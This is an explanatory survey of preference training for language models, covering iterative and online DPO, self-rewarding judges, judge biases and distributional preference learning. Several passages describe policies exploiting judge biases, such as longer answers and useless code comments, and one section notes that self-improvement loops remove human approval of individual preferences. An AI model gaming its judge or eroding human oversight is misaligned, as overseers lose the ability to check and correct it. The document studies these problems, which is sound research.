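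### Why advocates think PPO is unnecessary

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* places this kind of training between DPO and PPO in complexity, because it needs a reward model but no value network. The judge can score a batch before training starts, so the training step needs only the policy and the reference model in memory. Developers also don't have to estimate advantages or choose a clipping range.

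Fresh answers matter because RLHF moves the policy far from the starting model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites the assistant that Bai and colleagues trained with PPO in 2022. On average, the trained policy's probability for an answer was more than exp(25), or about 70 billion, times the starting model's. A dataset sampled from the starting model would contain practically none of the answers that such a policy writes.

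New rounds can also correct the problem in the three-answer example, where DPO moved most of the probability to an answer missing from the data. Suppose the policy now gives that answer nine times in ten and the good answer once in ten. With K = 4, there is a 34 per cent chance that the sampled answers to a prompt include both, and a judge that scores the missing answer below the good one makes it the rejected answer. PPO's KL penalty discourages this drift as it happens, whereas iterative DPO may let it happen and correct it a round later if the judge recognises the missing answer as bad.

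### RLHF Workflow, an early open recipe

By 2024 Anthropic and Meta had reported good results from repeated rounds of RLHF, but they used PPO and did not release all their data and training details. Dong and colleagues published a complete recipe for iterative DPO, with code, data and models. They started from Llama-3-8B, a now-old 8-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it themselves on public instruction data.

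They could not afford human labellers for every round, so they trained a reward model on about 850,000 comparisons from ten public datasets. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had supplied roughly two thirds of the labels. They also trained a preference model that reads two answers side by side. On the reasoning questions in a standard test of reward models, it was 95 per cent accurate, against 86 per cent for the reward model. They still used the reward model in training, because it can score eight answers in eight runs, while comparing every pair would take 28. A length penalty is also easier to subtract from a single score.

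Training ran for three rounds, with 20,000 new prompts in each. The policy wrote half its answers at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, which gives less varied text. The paper gives the number of answers per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another, so the policy wrote between 480,000 and 960,000 answers to produce at most 60,000 pairs.

In the published algorithm, each round trains on all the pairs collected so far, with β = 0.1 and the original fine-tuned model as the reference. To save time, Dong and colleagues started each round from the previous round's weights, which halved the training time without an observed loss of performance. One would expect this saving if each round used only its own 20,000 pairs, because three rounds would then process 60,000 pairs in total. Starting afresh each time on the growing collection would process 120,000 (20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000).

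The table shows the scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2 is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rates the model's answer above one written by GPT-4, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts and, in this version, does not adjust for length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
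| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| Iterative DPO with a different judge, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

Iterative DPO clearly beat offline DPO here, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on newly generated answers. The offline run made one pass through a different dataset, while the iterative run made two passes in each round and used a judge trained on ten datasets. Some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 labelled much of the judge's training data and also scored the chat tests. Dong and colleagues were able to raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.8, but the model then did much worse on academic tests. They chose which model to release partly by having people read the answers.

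Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, and reported results for each round. A larger gold reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers. Offline DPO and the iterative method's judge learned from the same comparisons, and each round used a third of the prompts. The iteratively trained policy beat the starting model 53 per cent of the time after one round, 78 per cent after two and 84 per cent after three. Offline DPO beat it 79 per cent of the time, so the iterative method needed all three rounds to do better.

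The project behind RLHF Workflow later applied the method to mathematics, where a program that checks the final answer can replace the reward model. In RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 30.2 per cent on five tests before training, 47.0 after iterative DPO and 51.8 after PPO. Iterative DPO also reached 51.8 when it started from a fine-tuned version of the model, but that version already scored 44.4, and the release lists no PPO run from the same starting point. About two thirds of PPO's lead when both methods started from the original model comes from one 30-problem contest, where the PPO model solved 13 problems and the iterative DPO model solved 8. The results suggest that iterative DPO gets fairly close to PPO on such tasks, but they are too limited to rank the two.

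### Rounds or continuous sampling

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a method they call online AI feedback, which collects new comparisons at every training step so that the data doesn't go out of date within a round. The policy generates two answers to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy is updated on that pair before generating the next.

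The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives a form of the method in which the loss can be DPO, IPO or SLiC, a related margin-based loss. The update treats the two sampled answers as fixed data, so it ignores how changing the policy also changes which answers it will sample. PPO's policy-gradient step takes this effect into account.

Guo and colleagues tested online AI feedback on Reddit summaries and on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Human evaluators preferred the online versions of the three losses to the offline versions about 66 per cent of the time on average. They also preferred online AI feedback to RLHF. Because the judge is a language model that follows instructions, developers can change what it rewards by rewriting its prompt, without training a new reward model.

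Continuous sampling is awkward in practice because the policy must keep switching between generating responses and training, and the judge must always be available. With rounds, developers can generate a large batch of responses using software built for fast sampling, check the judge's decisions and then train. If people are the judges, rounds are almost unavoidable.

Both versions discard information. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises online AI feedback for reducing the judge's opinion to a binary label and for using losses designed for offline data. In the pan example, DPO would have received the same label if the best answer had led by only 0.1 points. Training on the score itself would preserve the size of the lead, but the result would then depend on whether the judge's scale is meaningful. Iterative DPO usually keeps only the pair with the widest score gap among K answers,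 which makes near-ties less common.

### A fixed or refreshed reference model

Dong and colleagues penalised distance from the original fine-tuned model in every round. Other developers instead use the latest policy as the reference model. For example, *SAEExplainer* (2026), a system trained to explain features inside language models, uses two rounds of DPO, with the model from the first round as the reference for the second.

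This choice changes where training is heading. With a fixed reference model, the optimum is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β) however many rounds there are. With a refreshed one, each round multiplies the previous optimum by exp(r/β) again, so after T rounds the result is

π₀ · exp(T · r/β)

If every round reaches its optimum and the judge stays the same, T rounds with a refreshed reference model give the same result as optimising once against the original reference model with a penalty weight of β/T. For two answers that start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, refreshing the reference model each round moves the split from 50/50 to 73/27, then 88/12, then 95/5. With a fixed reference model, the split stays at 73/27 after the first round.

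Refreshing the reference model lets the policy keep improving when the original model was poor, but it also lets the policy follow the judge's mistakes further. A comparison with a fixed reference model should adjust the penalty strength β, because otherwise a gain from refreshing may come simply from a weaker penalty. Over many rounds, a weaker penalty affects both how far the policy can move from the original model and whether training converges.

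### Looking for informative comparisons

A judge can only compare answers that the policy generates. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes ordinary sampling as passive because it relies entirely on the policy's randomness. Exploration methods instead target answers whose quality is still uncertain given the existing comparisons. Many follow the principle of optimism, which treats an uncertain answer as one that might be good until the evidence shows otherwise.

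The theory usually describes each answer by a list of d numerical features and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them. Let v be the difference between two answers' features. The uncertainty about which is better is proportional to

√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ records the feature differences in past comparisons, plus a small constant. Suppose that 99 past pairs differed by one unit in length and not at all in accuracy, and that the constant is 1. Σ then has the entries 100 for length and 1 for accuracy. Another pair that differs by one unit in length has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit in accuracy has an uncertainty of 1. The second pair is the better use of a label.

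Dong and colleagues build their theoretical algorithm on this measure. It uses two policies. The first makes the best use of the comparisons collected so far. The second, called the enhancer, produces answers that differ from the first policy's in uncertain ways, while staying fairly close to that policy. They cite a theorem showing that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about d rounds of d/ε² comparisons each are enough to come within ε of the best penalised reward.

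A neural network has no such simple formula for uncertainty, so RLHF Workflow pairs the best and worst of K answers instead. This keeps the two answers different, and taking the best of eight gives a KL divergence from the policy of at most about 1.2 nats. But the judge is also most confident about the pair with the widest gap in score. That does no harm in RLHF Workflow, because its judge never changes, but it would be a poor way to choose pairs for people to label if the aim were to improve the judge. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) sets the more demanding goal of finding the pairs whose uncertainty matters most for improving the policy.

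Another approach adds an exploration bonus to the training objective and leaves the sampling unchanged. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the common form as the usual objective plus α · G(π), where G is the bonus and α its weight. Early guarantees for such methods became exponentially worse as the largest possible reward increased. At a reward gap of 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it is hard to tell from labels whether the gap is 10 or 12. Later methods avoid the problem by measuring the policy's shortfall in preference probability, where the difference between those two gaps is negligible.

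*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) combines exploration with a judge that keeps learning. At the start of each episode, the previous policy becomes the reference. An enhancer policy then searches for answers that differ from the reference model's in ways that past comparisons have not covered. This step uses no reward, so it can begin before a reward model exists. GPT-4 labels the new pairs, which are added to all the earlier ones.

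The method uses the reward model only after this step. Many reward models may fit the comparisons almost equally well, so the method trains the policy against whichever of them gives the policy the smallest lead over the reference. If one plausible model puts the new policy ahead by 2 points and another by 0.3, the method counts the lead as 0.3. Under the linear-feature assumption, Jia proves that the total shortfall over n episodes grows roughly as d · √n, which matches the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the range of rewards. The average shortfall per episode therefore roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

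Training for 300 episodes of 32 pairs each raised Llama-2-7B's average on five reasoning and knowledge tests from 48.4 to 57.1 per cent, over three seeds. Online DPO reached 50.8 and offline DPO 49.7, so fresh answers alone added only about one point. A second 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Jia describes the online DPO baseline as similar to a method in which the model judges itself, and it is unclear whether GPT-4 also labelled the baseline's pairs. If not, some of the 6.3-point lead over online DPO reflects a better judge.

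Removing parts of Jia's method gives more direct evidence. Performance dropped when the reference policy wrote both answers in place of the enhancer, and dropped much more when an ordinary reward model replaced the cautious one. These results support exploration, but they more strongly support treating the judge's uncertainty carefully. They only partly support iterative DPO, because Jia's method trains the policy on an explicit reward rather than with the DPO loss.

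### The cost, and the dependence on the judge

Sampling and judging make iterative DPO slower than offline DPO. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled comparison, three rounds took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 hours for offline DPO. Human labels would cost far more, so nearly all these studies use a model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the gain comes from the explicit preference model and that offline training can achieve part of that gain in less time.

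A poor judge can cancel the benefit of fresh answers. When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with the public UltraRM-13B, the AlpacaEval score fell from 31.3 to 20.7, below that of offline DPO. UltraRM was worse at reasoning and favoured long answers more strongly, and the policy's answers became 14 per cent longer. Dong and colleagues suggest that it may also have rewarded code with many useless comments. The problem did not show in the training loss, which was lower with UltraRM than with their own judge. Their own judge also favoured long answers. Subtracting a small penalty per character from its scores shortened the answers by 42 per cent and raised the AlpacaEval score to 38.1, but lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven points.

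Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a bad judge by flipping some of the labels in the original comparisons. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 53% | 78% | 84% |
| 30% | 66% | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| 45% | 52% | 24% | 19% | 17% |

With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, three rounds had almost no advantage over offline DPO by this measure. With 45 per cent flipped, offline DPO learned almost nothing, while iterative DPO made the model worse in every round. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the judge's hard labels. The judge picks a best and a worst answer even when it can barely tell them apart, and DPO treats the choice as certain. Few real datasets are as noisy as the one in the last row, but the experiment shows that fresh answers do not correct the judge's errors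 and that further rounds can compound them.

Advocates can reply that PPO has the same weakness, since it also optimises for whatever its reward model scores highly. Developers can also use a more reliable judge. For mathematics, a program can check the final answer. For open-ended questions, developers can refit the judge as the policy changes, but this requires new labels from a source more reliable than the judge, which in Jia's experiments was GPT-4.

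## The case for models that judge their own answers

In iterative DPO, a fixed judge limits what the policy can learn, and refitting the judge requires labels from a more reliable source. Self-judging methods use the policy itself as the judge, so nobody has to label new answers or train a second model. Advocates hope that training will improve the policy at both judging and answering, so that each round starts with a better judge than the last.

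### The self-rewarding loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) treat judging answers as one more instruction that a language model can follow. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on seed data consisting of 3,200 human-written answers from the public Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of judging. People had ranked the Open Assistant answers without giving explanations, so a fine-tuned model wrote a justification and a score for each answer, and the researchers kept the examples whose scores matched the human ranking.

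Under the judging prompt, the model writes a short justification and gives a score out of five. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for addressing a substantial part of the question and a third for covering the basics usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for expert, closely tailored content. Each round follows the iterative DPO procedure, with the policy as the judge. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts. The policy writes four answers to each prompt and scores every answer three times. The program averages the scores and drops any prompt whose answers all tie. DPO then produces a new policy, which writes and judges the answers in the next round.

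The loop depends heavily on the judging set-up. Before any training on judging examples, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings on 65 per cent of pairs with this prompt, but on only 27 per cent with a multiple-choice version of the five-point scale. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, most scores were 4, and the first round produced 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 for the full method. Rejected answers mattered too, as fine-tuning without them, on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, brought no improvement.

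### What two rounds of self-judging changed

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on seed data, so they ran DPO only twice. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, not adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
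| One round of DPO | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| Two rounds of DPO | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The final model also beat a model trained only on the human-written answers on 62.5 per cent of prompts and lost on 9.8 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Blind human comparisons on 50 prompts favoured the final model too, although the paper's authors made them. The gains were largest in writing, role-play and similar tasks. Mathematics and reasoning improved little, and the school mathematics score fell slightly.

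The improvement in judging is the more unusual result, because the model received no new judging examples after the seed data. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the judging instruction better. But the seed examples, filtered using human rankings, had already raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent, and the two rounds added only 3 points. Training also relied on an outside judge, since Claude 2 compared the model's answers to decide which saved version to keep. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

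### Labels without a judging prompt

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) needs no judge. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the method always prefers a human-written answer to one from the previous round's policy. This requires a human answer to every prompt, and it works only while people write better answers than the model. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from human ones, preferred and rejected answers come from the same distribution and the DPO updates cancel out on average.

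*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested SPIN on real conversations with ChatGPT, using replies that had satisfied the user as the winning answers. A 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 42.1 to 34.1 after one round and to 29.0 after two. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the winning replies came from ChatGPT, not from human writers. The model may already have been writing better answers than the ones it was learning to prefer.

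DICE, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, uses DPO's implicit preference model as the judge. It starts from a policy that DPO has already trained on an existing set of comparisons. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the program gives each answer the score

β · log(π(y)/π′(y)) − α · length

where π is the current policy and π′ is the reference model from the previous round of DPO. The best and worst answers form a pair, and the current policy becomes the reference model for the next round. Without the length term, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, so the program picks the α that brings this difference close to zero. Chen and colleagues also mix the new pairs with some of the original comparisons, to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned from them.

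Two rounds of DICE raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 20.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 18.2 to 27.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Prompting the same models to judge answers gave 14.1 and 21.8. Much of DICE's advantage came from the length correction. In the first round on the smaller model, self-labelled pairs alone gave 13.3 without the correction and 18.9 with it. These scores may be slightly too high, because Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose β.

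The implicit preference model seems unlikely to supply new information. If the first run of DPO reached its optimum for a reward r, the implicit preference model returns r plus a constant for each prompt. If it then labels new pairs according to Bradley–Terry, another ideal round with a refreshed reference model has the same effect as halving β in the first run. Any further gain must come from the length correction, the replayed comparisons, or correcting errors from the first run.

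DICE's judge was nevertheless fairly accurate on the policy's own answers. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons agreed on 62.4 per cent, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6 per cent. With only 500 pairs, the judge's lead over the second reward model could be chance. Swamy and colleagues found the opposite ordering on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, so the better kind of judge may depend on whose answers it ranks.

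### Making the judge more reliable

The original method uses DPO to train the policy to answer, but never directly to judge. Meta-Rewarding adds training in judging. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as making the model evaluate its own judgements, which improves the judgements' agreement with other judges. This training would not remove a bias that affects both the judgements and the model's evaluation of them.

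CREAM adds a regularisation term that favours implicit rewards that agree from one round to the next, on the theory that a preference that keeps changing is unreliable. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, instead compare two judges inside one model: the model's response to a judging prompt and DPO's implicit preference model. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained by plain self-rewarding, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as they would if both chose at random.

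Their method trains the two judges to agree whenever one is confident, and runs DPO only on pairs where they agree. If two judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 52 per cent of pairs and are right on 69 per cent of those. The method also averages four versions of the judging prompt and, in later rounds, penalises length. The table compares the method with plain self-rewarding on an instruction-tuned Mistral model, using AlpacaEval 2.

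| Round | Plain: raw win rate | Plain: length-adjusted | Plain: average length | Self-consistency: length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 | 22.1% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 | 28.8% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 | 35.0% |

Under plain self-rewarding, the raw win rate kept rising while the length-adjusted one fell after the first round, so most of the apparent progress came from longer answers. The self-consistency method did far better, and on the weaker Mistral model it also beat iterative DPO with a strong external reward model, 24.9 to 15.9 per cent. That comparison is not quite fair to the external reward model, because the self-consistency method also penalised length and updated its labels during training. Agreement between the two judges also does not guarantee accuracy, since judges that share a network can share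 its errors. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the labels were more accurate when the two judges agreed, so at least some of their errors must have been independent.

### Judging mathematics step by step

A score out of five suits a recipe better than a long proof, where one wrong line can invalidate the result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore have the policy judge individual steps. At each point in a solution, the policy writes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair. The candidate with the most wins becomes the preferred step, the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step, and the policy continues the solution from the preferred step. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs of preferred and rejected steps.

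They tested both ways of judging with GPT-4o. Its comparisons of steps agreed with human judgements 88 per cent of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32 per cent of the time. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, before and after three rounds of DPO.

| Model | Judging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
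| 7 billion parameters | Steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72 billion parameters | Whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72 billion parameters | Steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

For the larger model, about four fifths of the gain from judging steps came from two small contests, in which it solved eight more problems out of 70. The judge's accuracy on held-out steps hardly changed, going from 92.8 to 92.2 per cent in the smaller model and staying at 95.6 per cent in the larger one. The policy improved because stronger outside models had made its judge good from the start. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labelled reasoning steps selected the judging examples, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations.

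### A theory of why self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for the repeated loop. They replace the judging prompt with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives an answer:

rₜ(y) = log πₜ(y)

Each round maximises this reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, using the current policy as the reference model. The standard formula for the optimum then gives

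πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(log πₜ(y)/β) = πₜ(y)^(1 + 1/β)

An ideal round therefore raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. At β = 1, three successive rounds turn a 60/40 split into 69/31, then 84/16, then 96/4. At β = 0.1, one round turns the original 60/40 split into 99/1.

With limited data, a round can miss this optimum. Fu and colleagues measure the risk with κ, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If p is 1 per cent on every prompt, κ is 100. Long answers make κ much larger. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 positions, κ is about 38,000. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, after a single round on n pairs, the policy has no clearly most likely answer on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ₀/n), where κ₀ is the starting value of κ.

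Their main theorem covers T rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of order

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the policy gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers. The theorem assumes that both are above zero, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that β is no larger than about 1/√n. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding succeeds because repetition removes the effect of a poor starting model.

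The bound supports repeated rounds less than this suggests. Fu and colleagues define c to cover the starting model too, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets therefore starts no larger than the first, and the first does not shrink as T grows. Ignoring the constants and logarithms that the formula omits, any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

### Whether log-probability can track what people want

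The theorem concerns the policy's confidence in its most probable answer, not whether people like that answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so under the ideal procedure the starting model's most probable answer remains the most probable. After a few rounds, the model gives the 60 per cent answer almost every time and the 40 per cent answer almost never, whichever one people prefer.

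Log-probability can therefore be a useful reward where the model's likeliest answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which it outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. It is a less plausible reward for open-ended questions. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer answers usually score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token answer scores −13.9 and a 100-token answer scores −69.3. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that all answers have the same length. In practice, answers grew longer when models were trained on their own prompted judgements, whereas raw log-probability would favour shorter ones. The theory may explain why some models become more consistent when they train on their own likelihoods, but it does not explain the gains that Yuan and colleagues measured.

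### No outside signal after the first round

Critics object that nothing in the loop can correct an error that the judge makes consistently. The clearest example is length. If a judge slightly favours long answers, it picks them as winners and the policy learns to write longer ones. Nothing then leads the next round's judge, which is the same network, to mark them down. Chen and colleagues make this argument, and the answer lengths in both sets of experiments with judging prompts are consistent with it. Developers can subtract a penalty for length because they know about that bias and can measure it.

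A bias toward the model's own style would be harder to detect. All the candidates come from the same model, so a bias that favours them all equally cancels out when they are compared. The bias does harm if the judge prefers the answers most typical of the model, because training then makes such answers even more common. None of the experiments described here measured this effect. The same preference could also reduce the variety of answers over many rounds, a question that belongs with the wider evidence on collapse.

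The pairs may also become too similar for the model to learn from. Wang and colleagues point out that preferred and rejected answers improve together, which reduces the contrast between them. Where the two answers begin with the same words, the upward and downward effects of a DPO step on the probability of those words cancel. Small differences are also harder to judge, and DPO treats the label on a near-tie as certain. Iterative DPO with an external judge has this problem too, but coarse scoring out of five makes it worse once most answers earn a 4 or a 5.

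*Temporal Self-Rewarding* restores the contrast without adding outside information, by taking rejected answers from an earlier model and preferred ones from a later model. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that, early in training, the method had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 20.5 per cent, against 17.0 for plain self-rewarding. If the judge favours longer answers, the later model's answers will be longer, and pairing them with the earlier model's shorter ones strengthens the bias.

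DRIFT, Wang and colleagues' method, uses an outside signal. Its rejected answers are real replies that users complained about or asked to have corrected, and its preferred answers are fresh samples from the policy. In the dataset they used, signs of dissatisfaction were more common than signs of satisfaction, appearing in 12 per cent of conversations compared with 5 per cent. Two rounds of DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, from 49.1 to 51.7. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 42.1 to 42.7. DRIFT assumes that a new answer is better than the one the user disliked, and no judge checks this.

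### What human labels have shown, and who checks the judge

Evidence from held-out human labels is thin. The best sign that a self-judge can improve comes from Yuan and colleagues, who report that agreement with those labels rose from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent. They tested one 70-billion-parameter model, gave no confidence intervals, and used rankings from the same dataset that supplied the judging examples. Smaller models look like worse judges. Zhou and colleagues tested the prompted judge in plain self-rewarding on RewardBench. On the pairs it could decide, it was right about 50 per cent of the time in one Mistral model, which is no better than guessing, and about 60 per cent in the instruction-tuned version. A model apparently has to be a fairly good judge already before self-rewarding training is worth running.

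*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, though it may use outside tools such as verifiers and reward models. People start the process, and automated evaluation then steers it. Yang and colleagues favour this partly because human evaluation does not keep pace with such a system. This changes human oversight, because people no longer approve the individual preferences a model learns from. They choose the seed data and the judging prompt, and then see only the results.

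People could still audit the judge between rounds by labelling a sample of the current policy's answers, which would cost far less than labelling all the training data. At 80 per cent agreement, a sample of 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.8 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 60 per cent, but not a loss of one point per round. Auditing is also harder when the model's answers are too good for people to rank reliably, which is the case that motivates much of this research. If human labels are too poor to train such a model, they are also a poor check on its judgements, unless people can use tools such as proof checkers or tests that run the model's code.

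## The case for modelling how preferences vary and guarding against the worst outcomes

Human labels can check a judge only where people agree on which answer is better. Where they disagree, any single ranking goes against some people's preferences, but standard RLHF, iterative DPO and self-judging all learn a single ranking. Some researchers instead model how people's opinions of each answer vary. Others train the policy so that the people it serves worst still get acceptable answers.

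### How ordinary preference learning adds up disagreement

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the date, the standard the annotator was applying, and carelessness.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the money.

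Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

The Borda count does not reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose that 70 per cent of people gain 1 unit from getting answer A instead of answer B, while 30 per cent lose 10. On average, people lose 2.3 units when the policy chooses A (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1). But A wins 70 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, above B. With a small β, the policy gives A almost every time. The data and the policy would be the same even if the minority lost 1,000 units.

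A better algorithm can't solve this, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose half the people in one population gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split 50/50 when they compare the answer with its alternative, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish them.

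The ranking can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from the paper, 60 per cent of people value answer X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer Y is valued at 3 by 90 per cent of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values answer Z at 2. X has the highest average value and wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Y loses to X but beats Z 90 per cent of the time, so it wins 65 per cent of its comparisons overall and the reward model ranks it first. Without Z in the data, X would come first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers collected.

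Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. It also stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result, an outcome Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. However, it rewards dishonest voting. An annotator who likes X best, Y second and Z third can help X by claiming to prefer Z to Y.

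### A distribution in place of a score

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores, meant to show how its value varies with the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two forms. The mean-and-variance form gives each answer a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

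where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the choice that the annotator made. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92 per cent of the time. If both are 2, it wins 64 per cent.

In the categorical form, the network assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1 instead of using a bell curve. The loss uses the chance that a random draw for A is higher than a random draw for B, counting ties as half. This form can represent an answer that one group loves and another hates.

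Comparisons contain some information about spread because controversial answers have less predictable results. An answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 beats a poor answer with a mean of −2 and the same standard deviation 99.8 per cent of the time. If the first answer's standard deviation is 2, it wins only 83 per cent of the time. A controversial answer also does better than expected against good answers, and the network can infer its spread from such patterns.

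Distributional preference learning worked in a small synthetic experiment where each answer is a number between 0 and 1. An answer below 0.8 is worth its own value to everyone, while one above 0.8 is equally likely to be worth twice its value or nothing. An answer at 0.95 therefore has an average value of 0.95 but wins only about 53 per cent of its comparisons, while one at 0.79 wins 89 per cent. An ordinary reward model followed these win rates, as the theorem predicts. Distributional preference learning gave answers above 0.8 a much wider spread of scores, which would show a developer which answers to examine.

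The spread can also be used to calculate r² for a whole dataset. This is the variance of the answers' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance of the answers' score distributions. An r² of 1 means the answers themselves explain all the variation in scores, and a lower value means hidden context accounts for more of it.

This kind of modelling does not recover average value. In the 70/30 example, the mean-and-variance model still gives A the higher mean, because it must do so for any answer that wins more than half of its comparisons with another. It can, however, indicate that opinions of A may vary widely.

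### Scoring answers by their worst case

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data. Annotators had picked the more helpful and honest answer in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. A reward model trained on both sets isn't given the standard used for each pair, so the standard is hidden context. The two standards can conflict on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request, because a harmful answer can look better than a refusal by the helpfulness standard.

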